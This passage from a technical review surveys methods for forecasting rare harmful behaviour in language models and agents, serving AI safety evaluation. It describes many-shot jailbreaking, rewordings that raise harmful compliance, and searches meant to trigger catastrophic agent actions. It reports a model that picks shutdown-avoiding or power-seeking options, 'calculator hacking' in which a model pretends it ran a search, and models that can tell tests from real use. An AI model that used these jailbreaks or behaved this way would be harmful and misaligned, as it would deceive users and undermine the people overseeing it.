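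The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average, even if all the forecasts in the 72% were off by the full factor of ten. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors were usually differences between two very small numbers, and the average absolute error was below 0.02 in every setting.

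Jones and colleagues report in their introduction that 86% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That figure applies to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The overall figure is 72%, which includes forecasts from much smaller evaluation sets. The average error was almost five times smaller with evaluation sets of 1,000 queries than with sets of 100. However, the 86% figure also comes from fewer tests, because 100,000 queries per substance allow only one deployment set of 90,000.

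For safety, an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72% of the time. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the Gumbel forecasts tend to be too high. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces this tendency to how the method places scores on the line. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but the true rarity of that score depends on luck and averages closer to one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The method therefore treats the highest scores as more common than they are, and the line rises too steeply. A different rule for placing the scores would remove this bias but not the random error.

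The Gumbel method's advantage over the log-normal method was larger for behaviour frequency. Here Jones and colleagues used the probability of a key word given the words before it, because the probabilities of whole sentences were too small to cross a useful threshold. The Gumbel forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The log-normal method did worse with larger evaluation sets, probably because most of the extra queries were ordinary and added little information about the extremes. For aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, the Gumbel forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of about 300.

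A fixed sentence is a poor substitute for harmful behaviour because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three for the assumption that the worst query in deployment would be no riskier than the worst in the evaluation. But 100 answers can't measure a probability much below one in 100, so this more realistic test covers far more common behaviour than the main experiment does.

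The tests of misaligned actions have the same limitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues used about 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the question, for assistants in fields such as medicine, sales and law. They then forecast how likely the model would be to choose the misaligned option under the worst system prompt. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.15, compared with 1.3 for the log-normal method. When no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned option more likely than not, the errors rose to about 1.5 and 1.9 respectively. When they averaged results over groups of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two given answers is also very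 different from taking an action of the model's own accord.

All the deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating a million-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such sizes because the line needs to be only a few times longer on a logarithmic scale. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis gives a reason for caution, because if the true curve bends, the gap between it and the line grows with the size of the extrapolation. If high scores become rarer more slowly than the line implies, the forecast will be too low.

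### Estimating the risk of a single request

The forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities for the evaluation queries. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any answer that a judge would call harmful, rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. They use five open models with between one billion and 14 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, but they are ordinary assistants with safety training. All five gave harmful answers to far more of the 313 requests under repeated sampling than without it, even though none of the requests used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training).

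| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when taking the most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They draw answers from a less safe variant of the model, made by shifting the model's activations away from refusal, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant.

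The variant must be neither too safe nor too different from the original. A strongly altered model gives many harmful answers, but in words that the original would almost never use. To limit this mismatch, Angell and colleagues can blend the two models' probabilities for each token. They can also have the variant write only the first few tokens and let the original model finish the answer. Tokens that the original model writes have the same probability in both parts of the ratio, so they don't affect the weight. They try many combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests and choose the one that best matches the original model's harmful answers.

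This method gave estimates close to those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also tested it on flattery and invented facts, with 20 harmless but leading questions for each, and it worked for both. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

The brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per request, so the method could be checked only down to about one in 10,000. If none of those samples was harmful, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.03%, which is equally consistent with a weighted estimate of one in a hundred thousand or one in ten million. The comparison leaves out requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful outputs, so the weighted estimates for the safest requests are extrapolations from the method's success on riskier ones. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so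 an outside tester cannot use it on a closed model.

### Small changes of wording

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to test whether rewording a request changes the probability of a harmful answer. They asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, for 25 paraphrases of each request, without telling it to make them more persuasive. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests about biological hazards, leaving 309. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. A rewording that asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances" raised this to 28%.

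That is an extreme case, since it compares the original with the worst of 25 versions, and the lower figure is far below what brute-force sampling could confirm. But ordinary sampling supports the general result. Angell and colleagues took 100 of the requests and, for each, drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the wording with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

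An elicitation probability thus belongs to one exact prompt. Drawing a million answers to that prompt would measure it very precisely but reveal little about the probability when someone asks for the same thing in different words. Testers can therefore look for a rare failure either by drawing more answers to one prompt or by rewording it, and trying a few rewordings can take far less work than drawing thousands more answers.

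Angell and colleagues then used the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the risk of queries they had set aside. They assigned 30% at random to an evaluation set and used the rest as a simulated deployment. If *F*(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)^*n*.

For example, if 1% of the evaluation queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries will exceed it is 63%. The forecasts closely matched the results in the simulated deployment.

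This is an easier problem than the one Jones and colleagues studied. The formula uses the measured distribution without extending its tail, so if no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. The random split also means that almost every request in the simulated deployment had appeared in the evaluation set in some other wording, whereas a real deployment also contains new requests. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the line-fitting method, which would combine realistic measurements of harm with the ability to extrapolate beyond the evaluation set.

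### When the test queries differ from real ones

Jones et al. and Angell et al. each split a single pool of queries at random, so their evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones et al. say they do not study shifts between the two, and hope that future queries will usually resemble past ones. Work published in 2026 tests this hope by applying the line-fitting method to more varied prompts and by comparing forecasts with what happened after real releases.

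Even without a shift, a random sample can miss the kinds of query that matter most. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation set of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. The line would then be fitted only to common prompts, so the forecast could be far too low. A better fitting method would not solve this if the model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones.

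They tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The target behaviour was an answer that begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast for a 600-million-parameter model from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

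Jones and colleagues found mostly overestimates, perhaps because their prompts were more alike than WildChat's. A single model wrote all their queries for a given substance from the same instructions. WildChat's prompts came from many people with different aims, so a small sample of them is more likely to miss the worst kind of prompt. This suggests that the accuracy Jones and colleagues report holds only for fairly uniform sets of queries.

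Schwarzer and Niekum also created a deliberate shift between evaluation and deployment prompts. They gave a model a password with instructions never to reveal it, then tried to extract it with several families of prompts. When they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error in the logarithm of the probability roughly doubled. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes if the deployment is large enough. Test queries that resemble real ones on average may therefore still be a poor guide to the worst case.

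They propose fine-tuning the model until the forecasts become accurate. The training repeatedly divides a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of about three. It worked about equally well under the deliberate shift, but only because the training included samples from both distributions. A developer who does not know how use will change has no such samples. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that training a model to lower its risk scores can also make those scores a less reliable sign of safety.

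Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing with recent real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this for several models in its GPT-5 series. They took ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they measured how often the same kinds of misbehaviour occurred in real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and reports on behaviour common enough to count. The conversations were as long as users had made them, but the study excluded those with attached files and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, which probably removed many of the longest.

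Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could easily distinguish ordinary test prompts from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the interactions in every group of standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. A sample of past traffic therefore matches the distribution of real use much more closely than a typical test set does.

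Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate in eight.

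Williams and colleagues then separated two causes of error. To measure the effect of changing conversations, they had GPT-5.4 continue both old conversations with GPT-5.2 and newer ones with GPT-5.4 itself. To measure the effect of the test environment, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to the newer conversations with its replies in real use. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in conversations therefore caused fairly small errors in this case, but the two models were closely related and served the same kind of user. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result when a model gains substantially new abilities.

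Older conversations give worse forecasts. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Outside testers could accept that loss of accuracy, since they have no access to private traffic. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports a similar effect for general model quality. The topics, vocabulary and style of text change steadily over time, and recent test results predict a model's future performance better than an average over all periods. Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour within a single release often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next.

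*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead fixes a reference distribution of prompts in advance. It estimates how often ten open models and two leading commercial ones would use extreme amounts of computing resources on prompts from that distribution. Other researchers can reproduce such an estimate and use it to compare models. Applying it to real use requires an argument that real prompts resemble the reference ones, especially at the extremes.

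Replaying real conversations makes the test queries more realistic but does not make rare failures easier to detect. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest choosing conversations where trouble is more likely and then correcting for that choice, which would use the reweighting that Angell and colleagues use. This could still miss a failure that depends on an ability the model has only just gained, because the old conversations would give it no occasion to use that ability.

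## Why an estimate made at one length may not hold at another

Forecasting from a thousand queries to a million works best when the two sets of queries are alike. The steps of an agent's run always differ somewhat, because each one adds to the context from which the model writes the next. To extend a failure rate from ten steps to a thousand, a tester therefore needs to know how the risk changes from step to step. Almost all measurements of rare outputs come from short contexts, so for now testers have to infer this change from arithmetic, plausible mechanisms and studies of more common failures.

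### Constant and rising hazards

Let *h*ₜ be the per-step hazard at step *t*. The chance of at least one harmful action in a run of *T* steps is

P(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_T).

Each factor is the chance of getting safely through one step, given that the earlier steps were safe. When the total risk is small, it is close to the sum of the hazards.

Suppose one agent has a hazard of 10^-5 at every step. Another has a hazard of 10^-6 times the step number, so its hazard rises from one in a million at step 1 to one in a thousand at step 1,000. These hazards give the following risks.

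| Length of run | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.01% | 0.0055% |
| 100 steps | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 steps | 1% | 39% |

In a ten-step test, the agent with the rising hazard looks nearly twice as safe as the agent with the constant hazard. Their risks are equal at 19 steps, and at 1,000 steps the agent with the rising hazard is about 40 times as likely to have done harm. When the hazard is constant, the risk compounds at the same rate throughout, so a tester can calculate the long-run risk from short tests. The tester can't do this for a rising hazard without knowing how it rises.

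Repeating the ten-step test many more times would help only a little. In a million ten-step runs, the agent with the rising hazard would do harm about 55 times, roughly once at step 1 and ten times at step 10. The tester could see the rise but still wouldn't know what happens after step 10. If the hazard stopped rising there, the ten-step results would look the same, but the risk over 1,000 steps would be about 1% instead of 39%.

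Compounding can also make long runs look too dangerous. Suppose that one task in 10,000 gives the agent a 10% chance of doing harm at every step, and that all other tasks are safe. The average hazard at step 1 is again 10^-5, and the risk over a ten-step test is 0.0065%. Compounding a constant hazard of 10^-5 would predict a 1% risk over 1,000 steps, but the true risk is only 0.01%, because only one task in 10,000 can lead to harm. The average hazard falls over time because the dangerous runs fail early.

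### Measuring how a hazard changes

Medical researchers handle this problem with survival analysis, a set of methods for following patients until some event occurs. One of these methods, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, replaces each hazard in the formula with the share of remaining cases that fail at that point. If 5 of 100 conversations fail at the first turn and 19 of the remaining 95 at the second, the estimated chance of getting through both turns is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%.

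*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses this estimator for conversations of up to ten turns with small multimodal models. It counts a conversation as failed at the first turn whose safety score drops below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. For the models without the paper's safety training, the chance of finishing the conversation without a failure was often below one half. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and fits a regression that gives each step its own baseline hazard, so it doesn't have to assume a constant hazard.

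*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) finds that the risk of an inconsistent answer changes over a conversation. Abrupt changes of subject raise it sharply, while conversations that drift gradually tend to stay more consistent. All three studies concern common outcomes over a modest number of turns. They are a reason not to assume a constant hazard, but they don't establish how the hazard of a one-in-a-million action varies over a conversation.

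When the event is rare, testing takes many more runs if the hazard is not assumed to be constant. By the 3/*n* rule, 300,000 steps without a harmful action give an upper bound of 10^-5 on a constant hazard, and 300 runs of 1,000 steps provide that many steps. If the hazard can differ from step to step, a tester needs 300,000 runs that reach step 1,000 to get the same bound for that step alone.

### Why the hazard might change

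One possible reason is that models learn from patterns in their context. A model that sees several questions answered in rhyme will usually answer the next one in rhyme, without any retraining. As an agent works, its context fills with a record of its own actions. If it has skipped a permission check 30 times without trouble, it may be most likely to skip it again. The same mechanism could lower the hazard if the record shows careful work, since the model may continue that pattern too.

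Early instructions may also lose influence as the context grows. Transformers combine information from earlier tokens by attention, which gives each token a score *s* and a weight proportional to e^*s*, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a token in the instruction "never delete files" scores 5 points higher than every other token, which gives it about 148 times the weight of each. Among 1,000 other tokens it gets 13% of the total weight, but among 100,000 it gets only 0.15%. Real models have many attention components, and training can widen the gap between the scores of instructions and other tokens, so the dilution may be much weaker in practice. Dilution would also weaken a malicious instruction near the start.

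A third possibility is that the model has had little training at long lengths. A model may accept a million tokens, but most documents are far shorter, and so are most of the conversations in which it might learn to refuse harmful requests. The model may be less reliable at positions that rarely came up in training. The hazard might then stay flat over many tokens and jump at some length, and short tests would not predict the jump.

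The model's own mistakes could also raise the hazard, because they stay in the context. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance per step of making a wrong assumption that it never corrects, such as mistaking a live database for a test copy. Before the mistake it does no harm, and afterwards it has a 0.1% chance per step of doing something destructive. Over roughly the first hundred steps, the hazard is about 10^-6 times the step number, almost the same as in the table. The rise then slows because the hazard can never exceed 0.1%, and the risk over 1,000 steps is about 26%. The overall hazard rises even though neither probability changes during the run. It would stay much lower for an agent that checks and corrects its assumptions.

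These explanations depend on different kinds of length. The effects of attention and unfamiliar positions depend on the number of tokens, whatever the text is about, so padding might be enough to show them. Learning from patterns depends on what the tokens contain. Mistakes accumulate with the number of steps, and they can persist in a short context if the agent has written them into a file or a summary.

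### Reasons to expect that rates transfer

In ordinary text, distant words usually matter little for what comes next. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much recent text a model needs to predict the next token. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on passages from six collections, including news articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. They kept only the cases where a model with the full text predicted the next token correctly and confidently. Then they hid everything except the last 32 tokens and gradually revealed more until the model made the same prediction again, with a lead of at least 20 percentage points over its second choice. For 75–80% of the passages, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens.

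If an agent's actions also depend mostly on the last command and its result, a test that reproduces those few hundred tokens may capture most of the risk. This is probably a good approximation for much routine behaviour. The argument is much weaker for rare behaviour, partly because the remaining 20–25% of tokens depend on more distant text. If the same share applied to a 500-token answer, it would include at least 100 such tokens. A single token can decide whether the answer starts as a refusal, and that token could easily be one of those 100.

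The measurements also leave out the least likely tokens. In a second test, Vakilian and colleagues compared the model's whole next-token distribution with and without the distant text, and counted the two as equivalent if their Jensen–Shannon distance was at most 0.2. Short contexts were again sufficient in most cases, though by a smaller majority. With a stricter limit of 0.1, the pattern was flatter, and many passages, especially the shorter ones, needed nearly all of their text. Even the stricter limit is loose for safety purposes. If a token's probability rose from almost zero to 1%, the distance would be only about 0.06. The sampling methods in the test also discard unlikely tokens before the comparison.

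The experiment also does not cover unfamiliar positions. Vakilian and colleagues hid the earlier text by blocking attention to it, so every remaining token kept its original position in the document. This isolates the information in the distant text, which they wanted to study, but the model worked at the same position in every comparison.

Some agent software summarises old messages, which is a more practical reason to expect transfer. If it does so whenever the context reaches 20,000 tokens, the model never works with more than that, even at step 1,000, so a tester can measure the hazard with contexts of that length. The risk still compounds over the steps, but that is easy to calculate. The test contexts would have to contain realistic summaries, including bad ones, because a summary that leaves out "never delete files" removes the instruction completely, whereas a long context only dilutes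 it.

### Reweighting becomes harder as outputs get longer

Importance sampling makes it practical to measure rare outputs directly in short answers, but it gets worse with every token the model writes, so it is less useful for checking these arguments on long runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Each sample's weight is a product of probability ratios, one for every token. Small differences at each token multiply into very large differences between the samples' weights, until a few samples dominate the estimate.

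The usual measure of this loss is the effective share of samples, which is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. It is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to zero if one sample outweighs the rest. Suppose the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution and each token adds 0.01 to its variance, so that the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. After *T* tokens the variance is 0.01*T*, and the effective share is e^(−0.01*T*).

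| Tokens written | Effective share | Samples needed to match 1,000 equally weighted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2,700 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 148,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 22 million |

At 1,000 tokens, importance sampling would need more samples than naive sampling for many rare events. Real weights may not follow this distribution, and a better match between the models would slow the decline. Halving the typical difference per token would cut the variance to a quarter, and the effective share would then fall to 0.0045% at 4,000 tokens. But an agent can write that much in a few steps.

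Yang and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. To try to keep the copy close to the original, they add a penalty for moving away from the original's token probabilities, and they adjust the penalty during training according to how uneven the weights are. Their main test events are simple. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, continues the words "Once upon a time", and the event is that a particular unlikely token appears somewhere in the continuation. For events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, they report how many samples it takes for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth.

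| Tokens written | Samples, fine-tuned copy | Samples, naive | GPU time, fine-tuned copy | GPU time, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | 87 million | 230 seconds | 402,000 seconds |
| 30 | 255 | 77 million | 645 seconds | 1.07 million seconds |
| 50 | 1,103 | 92 million | 2,235 seconds | 2.12 million seconds |

The GPU times for the fine-tuned copy include training it. Its time advantage declines modestly, from about 1,750-fold at 10 tokens to 950-fold at 50. The sample counts don't rise steadily with length, perhaps because each length uses a different set of ten target tokens. The method therefore works well for outputs of up to 50 tokens, but 50 tokens is about two sentences.

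The growth in variance comes only from tokens the model writes. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer fixed input adds no factors to the weight. A tester could therefore estimate the chance that the next command after a recorded 200,000-token transcript is harmful. If the two models match as closely there as on a short prompt, the weights would add no more variance than they would for the short prompt. This would give an elicitation probability for that one transcript. To get the hazard at that step, the tester would have to average over many transcripts, and most of the risk may come from a few unusual ones.

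For whole conversations, Angell and colleagues suggest multiplying the ratios over all the model's turns, with another model playing the user, but they left this for future work because of limited computing power. Models that reason before answering add even more ratios to the product, because the reasoning tokens count towards the weight even if the judge reads only the answer. Letting the original model take over after the first few tokens, as Angell and colleagues do for single answers, would limit the variance but would help mainly with failures that begin in the part the altered model writes.

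### Avoiding the product of ratios

For some events, a tester can read the hazard directly from the model's predictions. Yang and colleagues do this to obtain the reference values for their experiments. At each position in an ordinary continuation, the model gives a probability for the target token, whether or not the token then appears. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, and averaging the sums over many continuations, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. For their rarest 50-token events, with probabilities of a few in a billion, the standard error was under 1%. The same method could work for an agent if the dangerous action always began with the same recognisable token. It would not work for a harmful plan that the agent could carry out in many different ways, because no single token's probability would capture the plan.

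Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need to reweight between models. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at set points to sort the unfinished answers into groups. At each pause, they copy answers in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

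Suppose 4 of 100 unfinished answers look as though they might turn harmful. The method could continue 50 copies drawn from those four and 50 drawn from the other 96. The four answers had a total weight of 0.04, so each of their 50 copies gets a weight of 0.0008. If five of these copies turn harmful and none of the others do, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. The estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, but a poor grouping makes it very noisy.

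Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic endings to children's stories, which had a true probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Their best grouping, which used the model's activations early in the story and a toxicity score later, needed about half as many samples as naive sampling for the same accuracy. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout needed more than twice as many samples as naive sampling, and random grouping needed more than five times as many. Even with the best grouping and 14,336 samples, the spread between repeated estimates was larger than the probability being estimated. They also tested single harmful requests on models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the examples they report for Llama-3.1-8B, the reference probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so these outputs were not especially rare.

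This approach might suit long runs better, because it has no ratio that compounds with every token. But nobody yet knows how well it would work there. The tester would need some early sign that a run would go wrong hundreds of steps later. Copying an unfinished run would also mean copying the files, databases and websites that the agent had changed.

### Searching through long inputs

Searching for inputs that trigger a rare output gets harder as the context gets longer. MHIS changes one token at a time, so the 65,536 model calls that Wu and Hilton allowed for inputs of about 30 tokens would be too few to try one change at each position in a 100,000-token context. Those calls would also process about 6.6 billion tokens instead of about two million. Many of the changes would make the context inconsistent, because if an agent's tenth command changes, the results of that command and everything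 after it should change too.

Sun (2025), in *Catastrophe Unveiled*, a project proposal for the part-time research programme AI Safety Camp, planned to extend MHIS to agents with long contexts and access to tools. The aim was to make rare and possibly catastrophic actions appear by changing the input, without altering the model's weights. Sun proposed several ways to speed up the search:

- changing several token positions at once
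- using a quick approximation to discard unpromising changes
- adding momentum, so that the search is less likely to get stuck
- adjusting the randomness with which the model samples its outputs
- concentrating on the few steps of a transcript that matter most for the outcome.

The simplest target behaviour was a one-letter answer. In an example Sun borrowed from earlier work, a model that controls smart-home devices must choose whether to sell customers' data. The full plan was for three to five people, each working at least ten hours a week, to produce open-source code, a set of rare agent behaviours for other researchers to test against, and a blog post. If the search proved too expensive, the team would use shorter contexts or simpler definitions of behaviour instead.

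Keeping only the important steps of a transcript would save the most computation, but it could remove what the tester wants to study. Sun gives the example of a transcript in which steps 2, 14, 40 and 72 matter most, and suggests giving the model only those four. The shortened transcript would leave out repeated patterns, keep the early instructions much closer to the end and place every token at a familiar position. If the model then took the harmful action, the tester would have found a real failure in a short context, but would still have to run the full transcript to see whether the failure also happens there.

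## Experiments that fill the context with examples

Researchers can test whether the rate of a behaviour changes with context length by keeping the final request fixed and changing what comes before it. In one early experiment, the text before the request consisted of examples of the unwanted behaviour. Unwanted answers that almost never appeared after a few examples became common after a few hundred.

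### From almost never to most of the time

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Anthropic's Claude 2.0 complied with harmful requests when its context contained up to 205 examples of an assistant complying with such requests. The longest contexts had nearly 70,000 tokens. The share of harmful answers rose with more examples in all four categories of request.

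| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 requests. By the 3/*n* rule, a zero in this table only shows that the rate was below about 1.2%.

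Anil and colleagues' summary, that the unwanted behaviour doesn't appear with 5 examples and is consistent with 256, fits some tasks better than others. The rate of insulting the user passed 50% after about 8 examples and 90% after 256. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, gave the unwanted answer almost every time after roughly 128 examples. A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and measured a rate of 31% after 128 examples.

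The rate of harmful answers also depends on the software around the model. With 205 examples, adding a short warning before and after the user's text cut the rate from 61% to 2%.

### The power law and what safety training changes

Counting answers reveals little when the probability is very low, so Anil and colleagues also computed the log-probability of particular harmful answers. They found that its average followed a power law:

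−E[log P(*n*)] = *C n*^(−α) + *K*,

where P(*n*) is the probability of the harmful answer after *n* examples and E is the average over requests. *C* sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and *K* is the level it approaches after very many examples. The law describes examples within one context, so it is separate from the line that Jones and colleagues fit to the number of queries.

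Suppose *C* is 16, α is 1/2 and *K* is zero, so that the negative log-probability is 16/√*n*. After 4 examples it is 8, a probability of 0.03%. The probability rises to 14% after 64 examples and 37% after 256. It grows about 400-fold between 4 and 64 examples but less than threefold between 64 and 256.

Ordinary safety training raised *C*, which made harmful answers less likely after any given number of examples. It did not reduce α or noticeably shift *K*. If training doubled *C* in the example above, the probabilities would change as follows.

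| Examples | Before training (*C* = 16) | After training (*C* = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 64 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 61% | 37% |

The training appears to have cut the risk by a factor of 3,000 after 4 examples, to about one in nine million, but by less than a factor of three after 256 examples. A developer who measured the benefit only in short contexts would greatly overestimate it in long ones. Anil and colleagues accept that raising *C* might be enough for a model with a limited context window, because the window would fill up before the probability became high.

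They also trained models to answer harmlessly after up to 10 harmful examples, then tested them with up to 30. Again, *C* rose and α hardly changed.

The power law also described how the model underlying Claude 2.0 improved on six ordinary tests, including trivia and common-sense questions, as the number of examples grew. Anil and colleagues conclude that harmful examples probably work through the model's general ability to learn from its context, which developers want to keep. They show that a simple mathematical model of attention would produce a power law. If one part of the network averages information from *n* examples, the random error in that average shrinks as *n* grows, and the gap between the expected probability and its limit is proportional to 1/*n*. They did not test whether real models work this way.

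Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α on many tasks. Short-context tests could therefore mispredict which of two models is safer at long context, as well as the rate for each model. For example, if one model follows 16/*n*^0.5 and another follows 24/*n*^0.75, the second is safer up to 5 examples and less safe after that.

The log-probabilities are harder to interpret when the answers are long. With a yes-or-no question, the probability of the unwanted word is close to the elicitation probability. But any particular paragraph is extremely unlikely, and the negative log-probabilities of full harmful answers were in the hundreds. These values fell, which shows a trend, but they can't be converted into a rate of harmful answers.

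Averaging logarithms can also hide the riskiest requests. If half the requests have a probability of 10% and the other half have a probability of one in a million, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.03%, although the average probability is 5%.

### Bayesian accounts predict a different curve

The power law fails when there are no examples, because at *n* = 0 the term *n*^(−α) is infinite and the predicted probability is zero. This is a problem for a developer who wants to extrapolate from an ordinary short prompt. Anil and colleagues also fitted a bounded version, *C*(1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−α) + *K*, where *n*_c is another fitted constant. It stays finite and fits better for small *n*, but they note that the better fit may be due only to the extra parameter.

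Bayesian accounts start from a prior probability that isn't zero. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, assume that a model has learned several patterns of behaviour, each with a prior probability, and that examples shift probability towards the pattern that explains them best. With two patterns and equally informative examples, the odds of the unwanted pattern after *n* examples are

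prior odds × *r*^*n*,

where *r* is how many times more likely each example is under the unwanted pattern than under the normal one. Suppose the prior odds are one to a million and *r* is 2. The odds are about one to a thousand after 10 examples, roughly even after 20 and a thousand to one after 30. The full formula also has a setting that lets each example count for more or less than one update.

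Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, assume that each further example adds less evidence than the one before. In their account, the log odds rise linearly with *n*^(1−α), where α is again a fitted constant. The probability rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. With α = 1/2, one such curve has log odds of −12 + 2√*n*, which almost exactly matches the earlier power law, 16/√*n*, at 4 and 16 examples.

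| Examples | Power law | Bayesian curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 14% | 98% |
| 256 | 37% | over 99.99% |

A tester who measured only at 4 and 16 examples could not choose between these curves, although they give very different risks at 64.

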